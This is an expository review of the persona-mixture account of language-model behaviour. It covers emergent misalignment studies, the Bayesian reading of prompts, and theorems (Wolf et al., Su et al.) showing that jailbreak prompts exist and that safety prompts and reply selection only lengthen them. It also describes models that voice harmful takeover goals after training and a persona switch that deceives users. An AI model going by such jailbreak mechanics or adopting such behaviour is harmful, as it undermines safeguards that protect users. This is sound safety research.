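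The close fit supports the idea that moving along one direction acts like changing the log-odds of a component, at least for yes-or-no questions. It is weaker evidence for two separate components, because a single trait that varied smoothly and added to the log-odds of the persona's answer would produce the same S-shaped curves. Wolf and colleagues report that good and bad statements form clusters in the internal representations of LLaMA models. These clusters could also occur without two components, because a network can distinguish two kinds of input without its output distribution splitting in the same way.

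### Emergent misalignment

If a model contains components for different personas, training it on one of a persona's behaviours should also make that persona's other behaviours more common. Marks and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which Betley and colleagues trained models to insert security flaws into answers to simple coding requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In another experiment, models trained to use archaic names for birds could answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states.

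Wang and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's activations after training that caused emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Several features were more active in the misaligned versions. The one with the strongest effect also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Amplifying this feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour. These results are better evidence for a persona component than the behaviour alone, because they link the new behaviour to something the model had already learned from text about such characters.

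In a LessWrong forum discussion of the persona selection model, a critic raised an objection to the behavioural results. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. If 99 in 100 were careless, a mixture over coders would predict that a model trained on insecure code stays harmless about 99 per cent of the time. The critic argued that the absence of emergent misalignment would therefore also have counted as evidence for the theory. A defender of the theory replied that the flaws in the training examples look deliberate, because they appear for no apparent reason. The critic disagreed and gave examples of careless programmers making similar mistakes. The prediction depends on how often each kind of coder would write those particular examples, and neither side had those figures. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

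Inoculation prompting is a more direct test. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues attribute this to what the code implies about its author, since writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice. Alternatively, the model may simply have learned to write insecure code when a user asks for it, which would explain the result without personas.

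### Traits, switches and lapses

Some researchers describe personas as positions on continuous scales. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines them loosely as collections of correlated propensities, and Nardo gives ChatGPT a profile of scores such as +0.8 for politeness and −0.2 for deceit. A continuous range of trait levels is still a mixture, with an integral in place of the sum, but the prior weight of its "bad" part depends on an arbitrary cut-off. If rudeness were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.5 would give α = 0.5, and a cut-off of 0.9 would give α = 0.1. Long samples could help to distinguish a continuous range from two well-separated components, which would produce some texts with many insults and others with almost none. A continuous range would also produce texts in between.

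A model may also compute its behaviour from the context without any stable persona. Marks and colleagues give several examples that seem to fit this. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered "No", and then reversed itself. When a user's entire message was the placeholder "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 continued it as part of a Python script. They attribute the first case to a failed attempt to portray the Assistant, and the second to a lapse in which the model stopped portraying it. Both explanations are plausible, but a theory is difficult to refute if every exception can be explained as a poor portrayal or a lapse.

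The paper also describes how a model could have personas without weighting them as a mixture would. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could do both by simulating Alice in general and switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive the user even though neither persona lies. A question about the Olympics is not evidence that Bob is answering, so the switch comes from a learned rule, not from prior weights on Alice and Bob.

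The strictest form of the persona account holds that post-training only changes the weights of components that the model already had. Marks and colleagues consider this too strong, partly because of an experiment with coin flips. They wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and had the model complete the message with the result. In one case the model assigned a probability of 88 per cent to "heads", which meant the preferred task, and 1 per cent to "tails". Across 50 variants it systematically favoured the preferred task, while the version before post-training was typically close to even. Because the result was part of the user's message, a model that only predicted what the user would write would not be expected to favour either outcome. Other studies have found internal features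 that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1 per cent of all features.

If post-training changed only the weights of the components, researchers could study an undesired component in the pre-trained model, where it is more common, and assume that it behaves the same way after post-training. If post-training also changes the components themselves, researchers would have to check that assumption in the model that users receive.

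## Treating the prompt as evidence about the latent behaviour

In a mixture over whole texts, a prompt changes the model's behaviour by changing the weights of the components according to Bayes' rule. A conversation full of insults is more probable under a rude component than under a polite one, so it raises the rude component's weight in the text that follows.

### How a prompt changes the odds

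Take the two-component mixture P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊ and a text that consists of a prompt x and an output y. Dividing the probability of the whole text by the probability of the prompt gives

P(y | x) = w(x) · P₋(y | x) + (1 − w(x)) · P₊(y | x)

Here w(x) = α · P₋(x) / P(x) is the posterior weight of the undesired component. Dividing w(x) by 1 − w(x) cancels P(x):

w(x) / (1 − w(x)) = [α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(x) / P₊(x)]

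The posterior odds of the undesired component equal its prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the prompt's probability under that component divided by its probability under the other. The chain rule splits this ratio into one factor per sentence, each conditional on the sentences before it. The logs of these factors add, so each sentence's evidence can be summed.

Suppose α is one in a million and every sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under the undesired component.

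| Sentences in the prompt | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior odds | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Posterior weight | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

The weight follows an S-shaped curve. It is below 1 per cent after four sentences, reaches one half after six and passes 99 per cent after eight. A tester who tried only prompts of up to three sentences would see little sign of the effect of longer prompts.

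The posterior weight is not yet the elicitation probability. If the undesired component misbehaves with probability b₋ after this prompt and the other with probability b₊, then

p(x) = w(x) · b₋ + (1 − w(x)) · b₊

With b₋ = 0.5 and b₊ = 0, p(x) is 25 per cent at even odds and levels off at 50 per cent. Splitting the same model into different components would change w(x) but not p(x).

The number of sentences needed for even odds is about log(1/α) divided by the log-likelihood ratio per sentence. In the example, training that cut α by a factor of 1,000 would therefore increase the number needed by only three. Wolf and colleagues use this logarithmic dependence to derive a bound on prompt length, which the next section works through.

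A prompt changes the odds of an obliging character over a cautious one only through its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the prompt given an obliging character divided by its probability given a cautious one. If people ask both kinds of character a question about explosives equally often, the ratio is one and the question leaves the odds unchanged, even if it sounds alarming. An earlier refusal in the conversation is more likely to come from a cautious character, so its ratio is below one and it lowers the odds.

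### In-context learning as inference

Researchers first applied this reasoning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it on lists of this kind. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model infers a latent concept that the examples share, such as the usual order of facts in a biography.

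In their theory, each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. The concept sets the transition probabilities. A prompt consists of independent examples from one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. The prompt is odd as a document because a biography would normally go from a nationality to an occupation, not to another person's name. Each join between examples can therefore give misleading evidence about the concept.

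Xie and colleagues prove that the inference succeeds if the expected log-likelihood ratio from the tokens within an example exceeds a bound on the error from its join, for every rival concept. As the number of examples grows without limit, the model's likeliest answer then becomes the likeliest answer under the right concept. The proof assumes that:

- the model reproduces the training distribution exactly;
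- the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts, with a positive prior weight;
- under that concept, every hidden transition and every token is possible;
- delimiters are not much likelier under rival concepts, and each example starts roughly as text after a delimiter would.

To test the theory, they trained small networks on about 10 million tokens from five such concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but stayed flat when the training data contained only one concept. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training. One result shows a gap in the theory. A recurrent network predicted held-out training text slightly worse than a 16-layer Transformer but answered 96 per cent of prompts correctly, against the Transformer's 85 per cent. A model's fit to its training text therefore doesn't determine how it responds to unusual prompts.

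*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) drops the hidden Markov model and allows a finite number of examples and imperfect training. It assumes that the network's next-token probabilities are within a small error of the true ones, and that text before and after a line break is independent within each component, up to a factor c₁. It also assumes that every token has a probability above some c₂ in every context, and that every component has a prior weight of at least c₃. The number of examples required is then polynomial in log(1/(c₁c₂c₃)), so it again grows slowly as the prior weight shrinks.

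The theorem also requires the components to differ enough that the average log-likelihood ratio per example exceeds log(1/(c₁c₂)). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ must be below 1/50,000, so an example must typically be more than 50,000 times as probable under its own component as under any other. In the case above, a single sentence has a ratio of only 10, so five sentences would have to count as one example to pass even this threshold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker evidence may well work in practice, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

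### Measured changes in log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues, whose steering experiments appeared in the previous section, fitted a version of the log-odds rule to their measurements:

log-odds of the persona = b + a · m + γ · N^(1 − δ)

The constant b is the prior log-odds, m is the steering strength and N is the number of example answers in the prompt. If every example added the same evidence, δ would be zero. The model lets δ vary because earlier work found that the benefit of further examples diminishes as a power law. The form of the discount comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025).

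Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely source of the answer. The predicted crossover points had a correlation with the measured ones of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B followed the same kind of curve but adopted the personas after only a few examples. The predictions were less accurate for traits that the network already favoured, such as an interest in science, where the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.87. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards an even split between "yes" and "no".

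These fits support the additive form of the rule, but they don't show that the evidence term is a likelihood ratio. Bigelow and colleagues estimated b and γ from the answers, averaged over many prompts, and never compared these estimates with the probabilities the network assigns to the text of the examples.

Coin flips allow a stricter comparison because the correct Bayesian answer is known. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona et al., 2025) found that models often start with a biased prior about the coin but then update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. It attributes most deviations from the Bayesian answer to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

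### The martingale test

A model that predicts exchangeable data by Bayes' rule must also satisfy a condition on its own samples. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and both are equally likely. The first toss is heads with probability 0.5. After heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.68, and after tails it falls to 0.32. The average of the two is still 0.5, because a toss that the predictor has made up itself contains no new information about the coin. In general, for all n and k,

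P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

This is the martingale property. The prediction may move with each new sample, but it must not drift on average.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it on six models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model between 20 and 100 observations, told it that these were independent draws from one distribution, and had it continue the sequence, usually 200 separate times. The data were coin tosses, draws from a normal distribution, or records of whether patients had a fever and a disease. One statistic compared the first half of each continuation with the second, and another measured whether a sampled value helped to predict changes between later ones. They then checked whether each statistic fell within the 95 per cent interval for a reference Bayesian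 predictor.

On coin tosses, most models passed when the path was half as long as the observed data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more frequent when the path was twice as long as the data, and at ten times the length the two models tested, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, drifted steadily towards 1. For normal data with mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed even on short paths. GPT-3.5's samples had too little variance (0.71), since a Bayesian predictor that knows the data have variance 1 but is unsure of the mean must predict a variance above 1. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated from the Bayesian predictor.

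A third statistic measured how quickly the spread between paths shrinks as the model sees more data. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian predictor, so these models made less use of each further observation. This agrees with the diminishing evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' fits.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Two things limit how far that conclusion applies to questions about behaviour. First, as the researchers point out, long paths are a severe test because small lapses accumulate. A 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each step gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 100 steps. Second, the property they tested applies only to exchangeable data. A character who grows ruder during a conversation would violate it, but a mixture could still contain such a character. The violations are therefore evidence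 against components that produce independent draws, and so against multiplying by the same ratio for every sentence, but not against mixtures in general, which can represent any distribution.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice question many times in one continuous text, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. They read the probability of each option directly from the network. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Unlike Falck and colleagues, they started with no earlier answers in the context, which may explain why the drift came at the beginning instead of the end. *Position* (2025) reports a slight drift over the first few steps even in networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction.

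Kim and colleagues suggest that the model reaches a coherent belief only after this initial phase, but their accuracy figures make that doubtful. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78 per cent of the time when asked once, but only 50 per cent when the researchers took its most frequent answer over a long sequence. Starting the sequence with five separately sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78 per cent. The stable belief was therefore not always the more accurate one, and it depended on how the sequence began. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

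### What post-training does to the likelihoods

The rule also assumes that the model's response to a prompt reflects how probable each component makes that prompt, though people who use the formula rarely say so. P₋(x) and P₊(x) are probabilities of the prompt, which in a chatbot is mostly text that the user wrote, and the rule predicts the reply only if this assumption holds.

Pre-training gives some reason to expect this, because developers fit one distribution to whole documents, which determines the probabilities of both a question and its answer. In post-training, they usually optimise only the Assistant's replies, which can change P(y | x) for a particular prompt without a corresponding change in the probability of the prompt.

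A common form of post-training shows when the rule survives. Suppose developers reward good replies and penalise departures from the pre-trained distribution P. The distribution that best balances the two is proportional to

P(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / λ)

where R is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If harmful replies to prompt x receive a reward lower by g(x) than harmless ones, the log-odds of a harmful reply fall by g(x)/λ. When g(x) is the same for all prompts, this amounts to a smaller α, and the rest of the formula still holds. When g(x) varies, no single α describes the trained model.

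For example, suppose the undesired component always gives harmful replies and the other never does. Suppose also that the pre-trained model has prior odds of 10⁻² and post-training multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by 10⁻⁴. The odds then start at 10⁻⁶, and six sentences, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, bring them to even. If post-training has no effect on prompts in some rare language, two such sentences are enough in that language, and the formula would underestimate the odds of a harmful reply. If post-training has been especially thorough for a well-known jailbreak, the model may refuse that prompt almost every time even though the likelihood ratio of its text is unchanged, and the formula would overestimate the odds.

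Some evidence suggests that post-training changes how models use their prompts. In Falck and colleagues' tests, the models that generally did worst were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only ones that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. GPT-3.5 also did worse than the largest GPT-3 model, which was otherwise similar. These comparisons are only suggestive, because they cover few models and OpenAI has not fully described how it trained them. The evidence from Marks and colleagues' coin-toss experiment, described in the previous section, is more specific. After post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities for user text were no longer just estimates of what a user would write.

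The chat format also marks which text came from the user and which from the model. Falck and colleagues had to paste each new sample back into the user's message so that GPT-4 would not distinguish its own samples from the data. A model may therefore infer different things from an insult depending on whether the user wrote it or it appeared in one of the model's own earlier replies.

However, all the models in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments had been post-trained, and their answers still followed S-shaped curves. The additive form may therefore hold even where the likelihoods lose their meaning. A direct test would calculate the ratio from the model's own probabilities for the prompt, for instance under a rude and a polite system prompt, and check whether the ratio predicts the change in the replies.

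### How the example changes with the evidence

The six-sentence result assumes that every sentence contributes a full factor of 10. The table keeps the prior weight at one in a million and changes only how the evidence accumulates.

| Evidence from the sentences | Posterior weight after six | Sentences to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 each | 50% | 6 |
| Half as much log-evidence each (a factor of 3.2) | 0.1% | 12 |
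| Total log-evidence grows with the square root of the number | 0.03% | 36 |
| Sentences come in groups of three paraphrases, and only the first of each group adds evidence | 0.01% | 16 |
| Each adds 80% as much log-evidence as the one before | 0.5% | never |

In the last row, the total evidence approaches a factor of 100,000, so the posterior weight stays below about 9 per cent however long the prompt is. An error in the prior weight matters less. If α were one in a hundred million instead of one in a million, the original example would need eight sentences instead of six.

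Bayes' rule still holds when the prompt contains paraphrases. Once the first sentence is in the prompt, a paraphrase of it is likely under both components and has a conditional likelihood ratio close to one. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to multiply ratios measured on single sentences. But if the sentences are independent draws within each component, a model that gives less and less weight to each new one departs from the rule.

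A model can also depart from Bayes' rule by giving more weight to recent text. In a prompt of ten sentences, eight might have a likelihood ratio of 10 and two a ratio of 1/10. If the sentences are independent within each component, Bayes' rule gives even odds in any order. If instead the last sentence counts in full and each earlier one counts 10 per cent less than the one after it, the posterior weight is 7 per cent when the two contrary sentences come first and 0.05 per cent when they come last.

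Real models do respond to order. When Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, the accuracy of a small Transformer varied by 10 to 40 per cent. Falck and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lu and colleagues in which accuracy ranged from near-record to random guessing, depending on the order of the examples. A test that uses each set of sentences in only one order can therefore miss the behaviour when a different order would elicit it.

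## The theorem that any remaining undesired behaviour can be prompted

If every sentence of a prompt raises the odds of the undesired component by the same factor, a long enough prompt will make that component dominate, however small its prior weight, as long as that weight is above zero. Wolf and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem, released in 2023 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They claim in the abstract that, within their framework, there are prompts that can trigger any behaviour the model has a positive probability of showing.

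The claim would be false without the words "within their framework". Suppose a model insults its reader with probability 0.2 when it has no prompt, but never does so when given one. The behaviour has a positive probability, yet no prompt can elicit it. The theorem's assumptions exclude this model, so the theorem's meaning depends on those assumptions.

### The framework and its parameters

Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It starts from a function B that scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), so a high score here means good behaviour. Write S(x) for the average score of the model's next sentence after prompt x. Write S₋(x) and S₊(x) for the same average under the undesired and desired components of the mixture P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊. Four parameters describe the mixture (all logarithms are natural):

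- α is the prior weight of the undesired component, and must be above zero.
- β is the distinguishability. However many sentences P₋ has already written, its next sentence must add more than β, on average, to the log-likelihood ratio log(P₋/P₊). This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two components' next sentences.
- γ is a negative number that limits how well the undesired component can behave. The framework requires S₋(x) ≤ γ for every prompt x, or equivalently that the supremum of S₋(x) over all prompts is at most γ.
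- σ limits how much the evidence varies. Over n sentences, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio must stay below n · σ². The main theorem does not need this condition, but some of its extensions do.

The model is "γ-prompt-misalignable" if, for every ε > 0, some prompt brings S(x) below γ + ε. Theorem 1 states that any model meeting the conditions on α, β and γ has this property, and that the prompt needs a length of

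(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Suppose that γ = −0.8, ε = 0.1 and every sentence scores either −1 or +1. The theorem then guarantees a prompt after which the model's next sentence is bad more than 85 per cent of the time.

### Why a long enough prompt works

The proof has three steps.

1. Evidence accumulates. Draw n sentences from P₋. Each adds more than β to the log-likelihood ratio on average, so the average total exceeds β · n. At least one text x must reach the average, and for this text P₊(x)/P₋(x) < exp(−βn).
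2. The posterior weight moves to the undesired component. By the posterior-odds formula, the weight left on the desired component, 1 − w(x), is at most (1/α) · P₊(x)/P₋(x). For the chosen text, it is therefore below exp(−βn)/α.
3. Behaviour follows. The model's average score is w(x) · S₋(x) + (1 − w(x)) · S₊(x). It exceeds S₋(x) by (1 − w(x)) · (S₊(x) − S₋(x)), which is at most 2 · (1 − w(x)) because scores lie between −1 and +1. Since S₋(x) ≤ γ, the model's score is below γ + 2 · exp(−βn)/α.

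Setting the last term equal to ε and solving for n gives the length bound with log 2 in place of log 4, because the published proof leaves a spare factor of two. This makes little difference. With log 1/α = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the published bound is 4.7, so a five-sentence prompt is enough even though α is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

This argument establishes that one suitable prompt exists. With the condition on σ, Wolf and colleagues also prove that a text drawn from P₋ works with probability at least 1 − δ if it is longer than both twice the original bound and 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences. An attacker who could sample long texts from the undesired component would therefore hardly need to search for a prompt that works.

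### System prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Operators can add text or select among replies to make a model safer. Wolf and colleagues show that, under the measures they consider, the theorem still guarantees a prompt that produces the undesired behaviour, but the guaranteed prompt is longer. In the table, β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that a sentence from the desired component gives against the undesired one. The examples use δ = 0.1 and take β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50 from an experiment with Llama 2 that the next subsection describes.

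| Safety measure | Sentences added to the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A preset prompt of m sentences that encourages good behaviour | (β′/β) · m + (σ/β) · √(m/δ) + 1 | m = 10 adds about 20 |
| A conversation with k model replies of m sentences each | k · [(β′/β) · m + (σ/β) · √(km/δ) + 1] | k = 5 and m = 3 add about 49 |
| Choosing the best of N replies | (log N)/β | N = 1,000 adds 0.35 |

In a conversation, the user also has to outweigh the evidence from the model's own refusals. The results for preset prompts and conversations need further assumptions, including that the undesired component is more likely than the desired one to write any given bad sentence.

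Selection adds very little protection because the undesired component's weight is already close to one when the prompt works. The proof assumes that the selector picks a reply from the desired component whenever there is one. The selector then returns a bad reply only if all N samples come from P₋, which happens with probability w(x)^N. To keep this probability close to one, 1 − w(x) must be about N times smaller, and adding log(N)/β sentences to the prompt achieves that.

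These results all concern a model whose weights stay fixed during use. Wolf and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that intervening while the model runs, for example with activation steering, might remedy the weakness.

### The Llama 2 experiments

Nobody can extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated them. They used Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model from 2023, and tested two behaviours from a published collection of test statements, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration". To approximate P₋, they fine-tuned the chat model on statements showing the undesired side of a behaviour.

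One experiment estimated β using the unmodified chat model as P₊. It measured that model's divergence from the fine-tuned model after prompts of various lengths that the fine-tuned model had written. The divergence stayed above about 20 per sentence for agreeableness and was roughly half as large for anti-immigration.

Another experiment tested the predicted prompt length, using a different fine-tuned model as P₋. In the theory, if the components never write the same sentences, the divergence between P₋ and the whole model starts at log 1/α and falls by about β with each sentence of the prompt. A straight line fitted to the first few measurements for agreeableness gave log(1/α)/β = 3, so the model was expected to change its behaviour after about three sentences. The researchers sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten prompts and classified them by hand. The share of good replies fell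 at roughly the predicted length, and a standard safety prompt delayed the fall by about one sentence.

The two estimates are inconsistent. A β of 20 and a length of three sentences would imply log 1/α = 60, but Wolf and colleagues give a range of 18 to 30. With that range, a length of three sentences implies a β of only 6 to 10.

The stand-ins are also poor evidence that the chat model is a mixture of the required kind. If P₋ is a component with weight α, the whole model must give every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it, so the log-likelihood ratio between P₋ and the whole model can't exceed log 1/α, however long the text. In the experiment that estimated β, the ratio grew by about 20 per sentence, so it would pass 30, the top of the reported range, after two sentences. So that fine-tuned model can't be a component of the chat model with a weight anywhere near the reported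 values.

The appendices explain why the results differed. In the experiment that estimated β, plain line breaks separated the sentences, and the chat model kept behaving well. The researchers chose this format for that purpose, so that the model could serve as P₊. In the experiment on prompt length, they separated the sentences with markers from the chat format, and the model adopted the undesired behaviour. The format had a large effect even though both sets of prompts showed the same undesired behaviour. A theory that treats the prompt as evidence could attribute this effect to the markers changing the likelihoods. The markers may instead have disrupted what the model had learned about whose text it was reading, which has little to do with the weights of personas.

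Wolf and colleagues classified each reply only by its first sentence, so a reply that began badly and then corrected itself counted as bad. They acknowledge that the theory would need a different scoring function for longer outputs.

They also ran the length experiment on the version of Llama 2 before post-training. It produced bad replies after a single sentence, but its estimated β was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that post-training both lowers α and raises β. These changes could cancel out in the term log(1/α)/β, which would stay at four sentences if α fell from e⁻⁴ (2 per cent) to e⁻²⁰ while β rose from 1 to 5.

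These figures describe a model from 2023 and may not apply to current ones. In particular, Bigelow and colleagues' results for later models do not support the assumption of constant evidence.

### Which assumptions carry the theorem

The theorem requires the undesired component to stay bad after every prompt, which is a stronger condition than it looks. A character who is rude to one kind of user and polite to everyone else does not meet it, nor does one who hides bad intentions behind mostly good replies. The proof needs the condition to hold only for texts that P₋ could generate, so a component that never stops being rude once it starts would be enough, but some models have no such component.

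Critics of the preprint pointed to a model in which each sentence is an insult with probability 0.1, whatever came before. Insults are common and easy to distinguish from polite sentences, yet no prompt can make them more frequent. The theorem does not apply because α would have to be zero. A component that writes only insults would give n insults in a row probability 1, while the whole model gives them probability 0.1ⁿ. The model must give every text at least α times the component's probability, so α cannot exceed 0.1ⁿ for any n. For the same reason, α would have to be zero even for a component that wrote insults only slightly more than half the time.

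A positive α is therefore a much stronger condition than a positive probability of bad behaviour. It means that the model, without a prompt, has at least some fixed probability of producing text that stays bad forever. An attacker then only has to supply the opening of such a text. The softmax gives every finite insult a positive probability, but it does not guarantee a positive α.

The next assumption is that each sentence adds at least β of evidence, however many sentences came before it. The table shows how many sentences are needed to accumulate the evidence that the theorem requires with ε = 0.1 if the k-th sentence adds less than β = 5. It covers the earlier prior weight and a much smaller one.

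| Evidence from the k-th sentence | log 1/α = 20 | log 1/α = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 5/√k | 10 | 26 |
| 5/k | 64 | about 3,500 |
| 5/k² | never | never |

With constant evidence, squaring α (from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸) adds only four sentences to the required prompt length. If evidence falls as 1/k, the same change multiplies the length by more than 50, so the length no longer depends logarithmically on α. In the last row, the evidence adds up to at most 8.2, so for log 1/α = 20 the posterior weight of the undesired component never exceeds about eight in a million.

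Wolf and colleagues prove that their argument still holds if the evidence falls as 1/k^η with η below 1, because the total still grows without limit. Bigelow and colleagues' fitted rule has this form, with δ in place of η, so the total also grows without limit if δ is below 1, though more slowly than in the original theorem.

In the last row of the table, however, the model would still misbehave if the undesired component stayed bad after every prompt. The evidence per sentence is the divergence between the components' next sentences, so when it is close to zero, the two components are writing almost the same thing. If P₋ is still behaving badly then, so is P₊, and the model behaves badly whatever their weights are. By Pinsker's inequality, the average scores of two distributions with divergence d differ by at most √(2d). After some prompt of 31 sentences, the components' scores differ by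 less than 0.1, and the model's score is below γ + 0.1.

The same reasoning shows that a prompt exists under the theorem's other assumptions, without β. The log-likelihood ratio between P₋ and the whole model cannot exceed log 1/α over any number of sentences. In a text of n sentences, the average divergence is therefore at most (log 1/α)/n for at least one sentence. By Pinsker's inequality, some prompt of fewer than n sentences brings the model's score to within √(2 · log(1/α)/n) of γ. With log 1/α = 20, a gap of 0.1 requires n = 4,000. Distinguishability reduces the length from thousands of sentences to five.

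Evidence can also stop accumulating because P₋ starts to produce well-behaved text, for example if a rude character calms down after a few sentences. The condition on γ then fails, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The theorem does not limit prompt length, but a real model has a maximum context. This matters little if the evidence is constant, because with a context of 200 sentences and β = 5, the guarantee still holds unless α is below about 10⁻⁴³². It matters far more if the evidence diminishes, since 3,500 sentences would not fit. A limited context also allows the prompt-ignoring model to have a positive α, because 0.1ⁿ is above zero for any fixed n. But the length bound then exceeds n, so the required prompt does not fit.

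### How often such prompts occur

A guarantee that a prompt exists places no lower bound on how often anyone will send one. For one particular prompt distribution, the mixture model gives an upper bound. Suppose the prompts are texts of a fixed length that the model itself has written, so that D is P. The posterior weight of the undesired component is α · P₋(x)/P(x), and its average over these prompts is

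Σ P(x) · α · P₋(x)/P(x) = α · Σ P₋(x) = α

Prompts that lower the weight must therefore balance those that raise it. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average α reaches a level t with probability at most α/t, so prompts that raise the weight to one half or more have a total probability of at most 2α. Even if the model writes without end, the probability that the weight ever reaches one half is at most 2α.

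In the example with log 1/α = 20, this limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. A tester who drew a million prompts from the model's own distribution would have at most a 0.4 per cent chance of finding one that brought the undesired component to even odds, although a five-sentence prompt can make that component almost certain. A vast number of prompts may reach even odds, as long as their combined probability is this small.

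The limit does not apply to prompts that people choose. An attacker looks for texts that are far more probable under P₋ than under P, and once one person has found such a text, others can copy it. If D never gives a prompt more than C times the probability that P gives it, the limit becomes 2αC. For ordinary writing, C might be small enough for the limit to be useful. But suppose one user in a million sends a particular jailbreak to which P gives probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Then C is at least 10⁵⁴, and the limit is far above one.

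The rate can also stop depending on α. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 comes from a source that resembles P₋, and 90 per cent of that source's texts raise the undesired component's weight to at least one half. Then at least nine prompts in 100,000 do so, whether α is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁸, provided the prompts are long enough. Training that lowered α would make accidental failures rarer under the model's own distribution, but it would protect against these prompts only by increasing the length they need to have this effect.

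### Later theorems

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without using a mixture over whole texts. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know, and a query, which is how the user asks. The attacker may change only the query. The concept determines which outputs are possible, and the query only changes their probabilities. The outputs are longer pieces of text, whereas Wolf and colleagues score single sentences. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful outputs exceeds a small threshold. A small probability is enough because an attacker can sample repeatedly.

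Su and colleagues assume that post-training leaves the harmful outputs in the support, and that the attacker can move the output distribution by up to a fixed distance. They then prove that a jailbreak exists with probability at least

1 − c · V

Here V is the share of all possible output distributions that are safe and too far from the threshold for the attacker to push them over it. The factor c is the highest density that training gives to any distribution in this region, relative to a uniform density over all distributions. The probability is over the models that training might have produced, not over users' prompts.

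V is usually tiny. If 100 of 1,000 possible outputs are harmful, a distribution chosen uniformly at random gives them about 10 per cent of the probability, and almost never less than 5 per cent. But post-training is meant to produce models that are not spread evenly. If it always produced a model in the safe region, c · V would be at least one and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Su and colleagues say the result holds as long as training has not concentrated the models in an extremely safe area. Whether it has, and how far a change of wording can move the outputs, are empirical questions.

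The usual penalty for departing from the earlier model keeps harmful outputs in the support, since it multiplies their probability by a positive factor. For harmful prompts, Su and colleagues therefore penalised departures from what the earlier model would say in reply to a safer version of the prompt. They tested this method against standard preference training, using direct requests and ten kinds of attack. Their method lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0 to 37.0 per cent on HarmBench, and from 28.4 to 20.9 per cent on 100 requests from AdvBench, a similar benchmark. A score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. Training can evidently make jailbreaks less successful even if it can't eliminate them, though these tests used greedy decoding and so could not detect low-probability harmful outputs.

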